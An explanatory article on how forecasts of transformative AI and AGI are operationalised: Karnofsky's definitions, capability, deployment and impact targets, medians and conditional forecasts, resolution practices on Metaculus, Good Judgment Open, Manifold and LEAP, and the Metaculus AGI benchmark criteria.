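# Defining Forecast Targets for Transformative AI: Benchmarks, Automation, Economic Growth, Energy and Industry

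## What a transformative AI forecast needs to specify

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as farming or industry did. Estimates of when it will arrive, often called AI timelines, come from surveys of researchers and economists, from websites where volunteers post probabilities, and from small groups that model AI progress. The published dates run from 2027 to well past 2050, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they are dating different events. One forecaster may be predicting when a system will pass a set of tests and another when world output will jump, though both may call the event "transformative AI".

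A forecast target is the exact event or quantity being forecast. Transformative AI began as a very loose idea. Replacing such an idea with something people can check is called operationalization.

### Karnofsky's definition

The term "transformative AI" in its present sense comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that "precipitates a transition" at least "comparable" in scale to the rise of farming or the industrial revolution. He wanted a wider term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. For example, a system that could only read papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would not be AGI, but it might still speed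 up science enough to transform the economy.

Karnofsky conceded that this wording left a lot to judgment, so he added a second definition. An AI development counts under it if it fits any one of three descriptions:

- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages.
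- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

He called this version "far from precise" too, and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The description based on jobs and wages comes closest to being checkable, since it has a baseline year, a proportion and a cost condition. But it combines a threshold for jobs with one for wages, and AI could meet one without the other. Office work is well paid, so an AI that took over most of it might do the work that earns half the world's wages while most of the world's workers, in fields, kitchens and workshops, still had jobs it could not do. The descriptions based on science and on surveillance or weapons depend on what people eventually credit with driving a historical transition, which could take decades to judge.

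The size of the required change is also unclear. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition mistook it for the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, which usually means something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. But if the measure is growth in total output, the computer age has already brought a large enough change to qualify. The world economy not quite tripled between 1760 and 1840, and it grew more than tenfold between 1940 and 2020.

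The probability of transformative AI depends heavily on how much change counts as transformative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI experts forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies that the statistician Nate Silver devised. On average, they gave a 35% chance to level 8 (comparable to electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). Their answers imply a 70% chance of transformative AI if the threshold is level 8, but 35% if it is level 9.

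A forecast that defines transformative AI as AI that "precipitates" a transition also needs to specify what that verb means. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written on choosing targets for AI forecasts, illustrates the ambiguity with a thought experiment. Suppose the AI of 2025 would bring about an industrial-scale transition in ten years if AI progress stopped there, and the AI of 2026 would do so in one. Progress continues, and the 2026 systems transform the world in 2027. The arrival of transformative AI could then be dated to 2025, when systems first became powerful enough, or to 2026, when the systems that caused the transition appeared.

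Both answers cause problems. If AI only has to be powerful enough to transform the world eventually, a forecaster who thinks today's systems would do so given several decades has to say that transformative AI already exists, and some forecasters do think so. That date also doesn't tell most people what they want to know, which is how long the transition will take, since a ten-year transition calls for very different preparations from a one-year transition. If AI has to actually cause the transformation, the answer depends on facts outside the AI. The same software would qualify in a country that adopted it quickly but not in one that banned it. Open Philanthropy's own forecast has this problem. Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, but Muehlhauser later explained that the organisation did not necessarily expect the full impact by then, only a decent chance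 that it would be more or less locked in, and nobody can observe the day that happens.

### What a target has to fix

Ordinary forecasting questions avoid these problems by being narrow and specific. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the net change in global coal-fired power capacity* (2026) is a typical example. Comparing it with Karnofsky's short definition shows the five things that a usable target has to specify.

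| | Coal question | Transformative AI, short definition |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Net change in the world's coal-fired capacity | A transition that AI precipitates |
| Threshold | None needed, since the answer is a number of gigawatts | "Comparable" to the agricultural or industrial revolution |
| Data source | Global Energy Monitor's dashboard, with its downloadable data as a fallback if rounding on the chart causes doubt | None |
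| Date | Calendar year 2026, settled when the data for the whole year first appear | The arrival of the AI, or the start or end of the transition |
| Who decides | The platform, by reading off the figure | Each reader |

The data source is usually the hardest item to supply for an AI forecast. Statistical agencies count power stations, but none publishes a yearly figure for the share of human work that AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. These thresholds are exact, but no existing dataset could confirm that a system meets them, so the panelists forecast whether, and when, more than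 half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. This makes the question answerable, but it means the panelists are forecasting a future vote rather than AI progress directly.

A forecast also needs to specify which event its date refers to. Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers post and update probability forecasts, has a long-running question about when the first AGI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a system that a company built and kept secret would not count.

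### Capability, deployment and impact

Forecasts of transformative AI use three kinds of target. A capability target is met when an AI system can do something, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A deployment target is met when AI is in use at a stated scale. An impact target is met when a social or physical total, such as economic output or energy use, changes by a stated amount. Karnofsky's definitions mix these kinds, since his test based on jobs and wages sets a capability target and his short definition sets an impact target.

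A forecast target with a cost limit may be met years later than one without. Suppose that in March 2030 a company finishes an AI that can do all remote work, which Epoch AI, a research institute, defines as work that people can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. The system has no customers yet, and at first it costs fifty times as much per task as a human worker. The target "an AI system can do all remote work" would still be met in March 2030. If the target had a cost limit like the Forecasting Research Institute's, it would not be met until the price fell far enough, perhaps in 2032.

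A second forecaster chose a deployment target, which is met when AI does at least half of the world's hours of remote work. To reach it, employers have to trust the system, connect it to their records and rewrite their procedures. Some professions require a licensed person to sign the work, and somebody has to build the data centres. In this story the date is 2038.

The third target is an impact. It is met when gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, grows by at least 10% in one year. Cheap office work raises growth, but houses, meals and hospital care also need physical labor and materials, which become the bottleneck. Growth passes 10% in 2044. A 30% threshold might never be met. Even an economy that doubled every five years would grow only about 15% a year.

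The dates in this example are made up, but forecasters do expect gaps like these. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, 69 economists gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. Even "moderate" progress included AI that completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs semi-autonomous laboratories. Yet the economists expected American output and productivity to stay close to their historical trends. Some pointed out that productivity gains came decades after electricity, cars and computers spread, and others cited the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Metaculus forecasters predicted that, if AGI arrives, world economic growth will be 7.4% five years later, more than double the usual rate, though only 35 people answered.

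AI might also lift growth before any system can do all remote work, if it is weak at most jobs but very good at a few kinds of research. On another Metaculus question, forecasters estimate when world output will first be 25% higher than in every earlier year, measured in years after AGI. In February 2026, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki, the median estimate was about four years after AGI, but forecasters gave at least a one-in-four chance to a jump more than a year before AGI.

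Small differences in wording can change the kind of target being forecast. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, three forecasters estimated when 99% of fully remote jobs would be *automatable*. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate was 4 years away, Ajeya Cotra's 13 and Ege Erdil's 40. All three were answering the same question about capability, so the gap reflects a real disagreement about AI. Two years later, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave about 20 years until "full automation of remote work". He had evidently moved towards earlier dates, but it is harder to say how far, because "full automation" could mean that AI can do the work or that it is doing it.

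### Medians, quartiles and conditions

A careful forecast of a date spreads probability over many years, and the single year in a headline is usually the median. The median, which need not be the most likely year, is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A forecaster whose median is 2031 gives even odds that the event will happen after 2031, if at all.

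Quartiles show the spread of a forecast. The forecaster gives a 25% chance that the event comes before the lower quartile and a 25% chance that it comes after the upper one. In the second half of 2026, the Metaculus AGI question had a median of November 2030 and quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The upper quartile is more than twice as far from the median as the lower one, a skew that is common for events that could be delayed indefinitely but cannot happen in the past.

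A conditional forecast gives a probability or a date on the assumption that something else happens. On Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters in October 2025 gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by at least 30% in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI. They were not forecasting when human-level AI will come. Quoting a conditional forecast without its condition can badly distort it. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected US economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 *if* AI progress by 2030 was rapid, which they gave a 14% chance. Their unconditional forecast was 2.5%.

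A forecast date can also depend on a condition that is easy to miss. The institute's expert panel has a median of 2050 for AGI, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, but these years assume that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. The overall probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between the median (50%) and the upper quartile (75%), this happens around 2057, so a reader who misses the condition would take a date about seven years too early. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's middle answers as if they came from one person.

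In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also urge the industry to pause. If companies did pause and no such system existed by the start of 2028, the forecast would not have been wrong, because its condition would not have been met.

Median forecasts for different targets differ widely, even on the same platform in the same month. In February 2026, the Metaculus median for AGI, a capability target with four conditions, was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The median was May 2040 for Aldred and Barnett's question *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), which uses a three-part definition based on large-scale impacts. For Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), where the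 threshold is 130% of the highest level of any earlier year, the median was October 2059, with quartiles of 2038 and 2134. Different people answered the three questions, with nearly 2,000 forecasters on AGI, 169 on transformative AI and 114 on GDP, which partly explains the 26-year gap between the earliest and latest medians. The AGI median has since moved earlier, to November 2030.

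## How forecasting platforms write and settle questions

Forecasting platforms turn a target into a question with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers can reasonably interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

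### Rules for writing a question

Metaculus wants every question to pass the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who can see the future could say definitely whether its criteria had come true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example that fails, because even a clairvoyant would not know what to count as a goal. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several testable ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" these include whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

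Naming a data source removes much of the doubt about how a question will be settled. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts with "Will Congress do a good job?" and improves it to whether Congress' approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026. Because pollsters disagree, its best version specifies the New York Times' approval tracker and the first update after that date.

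The question writer also has to decide whether the question is about what a source will report or about the underlying fact. For example, a question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic is about the organisation's behaviour, while one about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record "according to NASA" is really about the temperature. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* treats the true answer as the target unless the writer specifies otherwise, and recommends listing fallback sources. If a source disappears or becomes inadequate, Metaculus staff try to find an equivalent. This problem is especially likely to affect long-range AI questions. One well-known Metaculus question, for instance, relies on the standard of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest that no longer takes place.

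Good Judgment Open has default rules for questions that leave such details out. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, staff rely on credible public reporting, from Reuters or the BBC for example, and may review a source's figures for obvious errors. A United Nations agency once published data for Pakistan that were a thousand times too high, and corrected them after Good Judgment Open got in touch. For economic statistics, the platform uses the first release and ignores revisions. If a question about explosive growth set a 10% threshold, a year first estimated at 9.8% would miss it even if statisticians later raised the figure to 10.1%.

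Rarely needed details can go into fine print below the main criteria, but the headline should match what the criteria cover. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points to a market on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, in which many traders lost money because the headline didn't match the rules. The commenter adds that demanding Metaculus' level of precision would put many people off writing questions.

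Even precise criteria can miss the point. *Best practices for question writing* describes several ways this happens, using AI examples:

- An event can meet the wording by accident. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would resolve Yes if the US government took over Ford to keep its car factories running, because Ford also had a self-driving research division.
- The answer can depend on something uninteresting. A forecast of when AI will play the video game Angry Birds at a superhuman level, without hand-written knowledge, mostly depends on whether anyone competent bothers to try.
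- The threshold can be in the wrong place. The date when AI can do 100% of jobs may come long after the date for 99.999%, because of a few odd jobs that nobody cares about.

Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. This favours questions that a published number can settle, and few of the things people want to know about transformative AI have such a number.

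### Rewriting a bad question

The question "Will AI transform the economy by 2035?" fails the clairvoyance test because most of its terms are ambiguous. "The economy" could mean the US economy or the world's, "transform" has no threshold, and "by 2035" may or may not include 2035 itself. Someone would also have to decide how much of the change was due to AI.

The first repair is to choose an event and a threshold. Jobs, prices or company profits would all be reasonable choices, but suppose the author cares about total output:

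*Will AI cause world output to grow by at least 10% in one year?*

A clairvoyant would still struggle with "cause". No statistical agency publishes the share of growth that AI was responsible for, and economists could argue about it for decades. The author can simply drop the cause, at the price of letting in growth that has nothing to do with AI. The likeliest impostor is a recovery from disaster. If a war cut world output by 15%, merely getting back to the old level would require growth of almost 18%. Measuring from the previous peak excludes such recoveries:

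*Will world output in any year be at least 10% higher than in every earlier year?*

A question about world economic growth can use the World Bank's figures for world GDP in constant US dollars, which are adjusted for inflation. The question writer has to pick one series and stick to it, because growth rates differ depending on whether statisticians combine countries' GDPs at market exchange rates or adjust for local prices. Both GDP figures used to calculate growth should also come from the same edition of the data, since the World Bank occasionally changes the base year for its constant dollars.

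Then come the dates and the awkward cases. Figures for 2035 will not appear until 2036, so the question has to stay unresolved past the last year it covers. The World Bank might stop publishing the series, or it might revise a figure from just below the threshold to just above it. The finished question could read:

> **Will world GDP rise at least 10% above its previous peak in any year from 2027 to 2035?** This question resolves Yes if, according to the World Bank, world GDP in constant US dollars in any calendar year from 2027 to 2035 is at least 10% above its highest level in any earlier year. Otherwise it resolves No. For each year, both values come from the first World Bank edition with a figure for that year, and later revisions do not count. If the World Bank publishes no figure within 18 months of the end of a year, the International Monetary Fund's world growth rates at market exchange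 rates apply instead. If neither source covers every year and no year has qualified, the question is annulled. The cause of the growth does not matter.

A moderator could settle this question in a few minutes, but it no longer mentions AI. If AI did a third of the world's office work in 2035 and output grew by 5%, the answer would be No, even though many people would think the economy had been transformed.

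### When the criteria run out

A platform resolves a question as ambiguous, closing it without an answer, when the criteria do not determine the outcome. Until April 2023, Metaculus used the label "ambiguous" for all such closures. It now uses it only when the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict or the data never appeared. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question does not cover them, or when one of the question's assumptions has failed. It also annuls conditional questions whose condition is never met. Forecasters get no score in any of these cases.

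Unscored outcomes can distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI question has a 30% chance of resolving Yes, a 30% chance of resolving No and a 40% chance of being annulled. Annulled questions aren't scored, so the best forecast to submit is 50%, the chance of Yes if the question isn't annulled. A reader who took this as the overall chance of Yes would overestimate it by 20 percentage points.

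Instead of closing a question, somebody can be asked to interpret it. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100. By late 2021 it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something "regularly", and an arbiter had to settle the matter, according to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. Metaculus similarly uses a Resolution Council for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The question's criteria name one or more people who will choose the answer that fits best.

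*Systematizing Epistemics* describes two ways to define a question. Question writers can "front-load" the work by writing detailed rules, or "back-load" it by stating general principles and a procedure for filling in details later. Good Judgment Open deliberately leaves some questions loose, particularly those about military operations, because an important event can happen in many ways and a narrow question might miss the one that occurs. Back-loading works only if forecasters trust whoever will decide the details later, and if that person is still available to do so.

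A set of markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, shows what can go wrong when a question is vague and its creator leaves. The person who creates a Manifold market normally settles it. A user called RemNi created about two dozen markets on whether AGI would arrive by various dates up to 2048. In the 2023 description of one of them, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, AGI is a system that could in theory handle all the intellectual work that people can and that has to, among other things, "learn quickly". RemNi then deleted the account, so traders could not ask the creator how fast the system had to learn.

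A moderator, dreev, tried to find a definition and disclosed having bet heavily on No in these markets. dreev first proposed copying a more prominent Manifold market that requires an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test. Several traders objected, and some seemed to have bet No because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test. Another candidate was the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, but one trader argued that an AI could replace a remote programmer without being able to learn from experience. dreev also offered the definition from a market of their own. Cancelling the markets was also unpopular because it would take back profits that people had made years earlier.

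dreev expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to meet, which would have helped their own bets, and so leaned towards the Turing test to avoid any accusation of bias. That was an honest way to handle the conflict, but it still meant that the moderator's bets affected the choice of definition. For the 2026 market it hardly mattered, because traders put the chance of AGI at about 1% anyway. In the markets for later years, an AI could plausibly meet one definition and fail another.

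### Rigor, relevance and clusters of questions

Question writers face a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock observe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that questions about long-run outcomes may take decades to settle, while questions that settle quickly often have a doubtful connection to the outcomes people care about. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued against insisting on verifiable targets.

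The usual remedy is to ask a cluster of narrow questions that together shed light on a broad one. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind Good Judgment Open, was already doing this a decade ago. Campbell (2015) mentions a cluster on European integration that included the 2014 Scottish independence referendum. Karger and his co-authors want each question in a cluster to correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the other questions, since a second question that always moves with the first adds little information.

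Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, turned clusters of questions into numbers for Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wanted to know whether tensions between the United States and China would rise. Because tensions can't be measured directly, they chose four measurable quantities, projected each one from past data, and asked roughly 1,000 registered forecasters to predict them. The gap between the forecast and the projection is the "trend departure". To put different measures on one scale, they divided each gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

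For trade in 2021, for example, forecasters expected $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was 142 ÷ 156, or about 0.9. The departure was 1.1 for Chinese visas for people with extraordinary ability, 0.5 for unfavourable American opinion of China, and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The four departures averaged about 0.6 in the direction of rising tension.

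The result depends on the choice of weights, which the data cannot determine. Giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth would raise the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues did not combine everything into a single score for each scenario, because another round of weighting would have added error without much insight.

A cluster for the 2035 question could add the share of working hours in which people use AI, employment in office jobs, and AI's share of electricity use. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel about all three. In 2025 the median expert expected American white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. This slowdown would also be a departure from trend, and it would show up long before world output grew by 10% in a year. A recession could also slow office employment, so forecasters need the other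 questions as well.

Choosing the questions is a research problem. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three unusually accurate general forecasters to find events that would change their minds about AI risk, and drew 75 questions from the interviews. The researchers then estimated how much knowing each answer would help a forecaster predict whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Clusters of related questions take a lot of resources, though, and Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, adds that forecasters can find near-identical questions dull.

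### Questions that settle too late

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the group Samotsvety, describes further problems with AI questions that settle decades away. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions and correcting their habits, and a question about 2050 gives them almost no chance to do this. Practicing on short-term questions may even build the wrong habits, because someone who always predicts no change will look excellent for a long time. For example, a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year takes 50 years on average to arrive. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%.

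Automation is hard to define over such periods because businesses change what they sell. Sempere's example is a restaurant that redesigns its menu and service to suit machines instead of automating its existing kitchen. Similarly, portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls. A question about the share of today's tasks that machines perform could miss such changes.

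Incentives to forecast honestly also weaken. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared difference between the forecast and what happened for each possible outcome. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that then happened scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and lower is better. This rule rewards honesty as long as a good score is worth the same whatever happens, which might not be the case. Sempere points out that a forecaster has a reason to answer No to "will we get unimaginable wealth?", because prize money would be worth much less if the answer were Yes.

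The effect can be large. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of unimaginable wealth, and expects a good score to be worth only a tenth as much in that case. The forecast that maximises the expected reward is then

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to collect a reward. Many volunteers probably report what they believe anyway, but out of pride or habit rather than because of the scoring rule.

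A forecast can also change the outcome. If governments act because a forecast gives a high probability of disaster, and the disaster never comes, the forecast will look wrong. Platforms could avoid this by asking how likely the disaster is if nobody acts, but they couldn't settle that question if somebody did act.

One response is to score forecasters against other forecasters' predictions instead of waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median forecast. Feedback arrives within days, even for a question about 2100. In an experiment reported in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. The researchers could only check this on questions with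 known answers. For an event without precedent, two teams could agree closely and both be wrong. The method also fails if the teams collude or settle on an obvious number instead of working out a forecast.

### Settlement by panel vote

The Forecasting Research Institute uses an idea related to reciprocal scoring in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's monthly surveys cover computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The institute settles most questions using published data. For a few broad ones, including the AGI question, it will ask the panelists what happened and score earlier forecasts against their answers. Unlike reciprocal scoring, which compares forecasts with other forecasts, this method uses answers that panelists give after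 seeing the outcome.

Nate Silver's impact scale, which LEAP uses, shows why it is tempting to rely on judgment. Each level has a label and familiar examples.

| Level | Label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the printing press, the Industrial Revolution |
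| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Anyone can understand this scale, and no statistic could replace it. But its levels are so wide that Level 9 contains both the printing press and agriculture. A forecaster who expects AI to matter as much as printing did would therefore choose the same level as one who expects transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

The scale is better for tracking changes in opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level for 2040 rose from 38% to 53% between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The size of that second change is hard to judge because the levels are ranks, and the distances between them are unknown.

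In its first wave, LEAP also gave panelists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard scientific problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between the two. All three are defined by what AI can do at no more than the cost of a human professional. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

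The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the figure was a share of votes, not a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

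titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the difference. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that 49 out of 57 panelists would recognise it if it happened, and that about a fifth of them would pick "rapid" even if it did not. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the average expected vote:

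0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

If LEAP scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the vote share in the likelier case. Neither this number nor the earlier one matches the 23%. Probably few panelists did this calculation, too. The question ran to three and a half pages, and at least one highly accurate forecaster admitted to answering with a plain probability. So the 23% is probably a mixture of vote shares and probabilities, in unknown proportions.

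The institute corrected the report's wording to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the question itself, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress" because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether it happened, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking forecasters to predict the panel separates their stubbornness from useful information, since a person who will call progress rapid no matter what can still predict accurately what everyone else will say. Karger also thought the effect on the report was small, because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings.

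There is a good argument for using countable votes, but it does not require asking for vote shares. In LEAP's AGI question, forecasters estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which is at least a definite event. titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely each scenario is, then adding questions about the panel that the institute can score. The direct answers could never be scored, but readers would know what they meant.

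Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. On software, at least, progress has been closer to the faster view. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about three hours with 80% success. Still, readers already disagree about whether the slow scenario is almost impossible or already true, so the panelists who vote in 2030 may disagree too.

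## Benchmark scores and test batteries

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Benchmark scores make convenient capability targets because anyone with access to the test and the AI system can measure them. Some forecasting questions combine several tests into a battery, and a single system has to pass all of them.

### The two Metaculus AGI questions

The most quoted AGI forecasts come from two Metaculus questions, each with a battery of four criteria. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has the easier tests. The other question omits the word "weakly", has harder tests, and is the one people usually mean by "the Metaculus AGI forecast".

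| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could pass | "a typical college-educated human", easily | "at least some humans" |
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Reliably passes a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 90% average on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
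| Problem solving | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, counting one answer per problem |
| Acting | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions |
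| Median forecast | 17 October 2027 (in October 2025) | November 2030 (in the second half of 2026) |

In a Turing test, judges converse with hidden partners and try to pick out the machine. In the adversarial version, they ask questions designed to expose it. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes some common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. The SAT is an American university entrance exam. The video game Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because it gives players so few points early on.

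The two medians have moved in opposite directions. Metaculus forecasters' median date for weakly general AI was once 18 October 2025, according to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, but by the end of that month it was two years later. The median for the stronger question moved earlier, from June 2033 (as of October 2025) to September 2032 (as of March 2026) and then to November 2030. AI was improving quickly throughout, so the delay in the weaker forecast probably comes from its criteria.

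Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He counted three of the four weaker criteria as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game was left. But he credited three different models, and the question requires one "unified" system. A newer model can presumably do all three. Showing that it was trained on fewer than ten SAT exams would be harder, because developers train on enormous collections of text and rarely disclose their contents.

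No company has much to gain from getting a leading model through the game Montezuma's Revenge under the stated conditions. One trader on the Manifold market bet against weak AGI because of this criterion and the "unified system" rule. As with the Angry Birds question, forecasters may mostly be predicting when somebody will try.

People disagree about whether the stronger question is too easy or too hard. A system could do every office job and still fail because it can't build a model car. But a single demonstration is enough, so a robot trained on little besides model kits might pass a criterion meant to show "general robotic capabilities". Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could qualify. Its traders, of whom there were only seven, gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus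 question won't deserve the name AGI.

The Turing test criterion is also vague. The AI has to pass "reliably", yet one demonstration is enough, and the number of judges it must fool is not specified. Metaculus administrators decide whether the test was well designed. A later Metaculus question is more precise. It requires at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human participants, and everyone involved must know how AI systems typically fail.

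The stronger question's criteria have also become slightly easier to meet. An older version, preserved in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required the 90% average and at least 75% in every subject of the Hendrycks dataset. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. Early and late forecasts therefore share a title and a chart but answer slightly different questions.

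The older version of the Metaculus question can settle in three ways: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "I do think we're there", but as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, he gave no definition or test. His remark doesn't meet the second condition, which would require OpenAI to say that Astra can pass all four tests, including the Ferrari test.

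### The end of the Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing-test contest that last took place in 2019. Its silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a typed conversation, and no program ever won it. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) required the contest itself to award that medal. Only five people made forecasts, and their median was July 2031. The question closed in March 2025 and resolved as ambiguous. Under Metaculus' current definitions, "annulled" might have been the better label, since the question depended on the contest continuing.

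The weakly general AI question can be resolved without the contest because its criteria require only a test "of the type" that would win the medal. Someone still has to run such a test and judge whether it is similar enough. A separate Metaculus question on this, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted 791 forecasters. It closed with a community forecast of 60% and then awaited resolution. A question writer who relies on a contest would do better to copy its rules into the criteria, so that someone else can run the test if the organisers stop.

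### Time horizons

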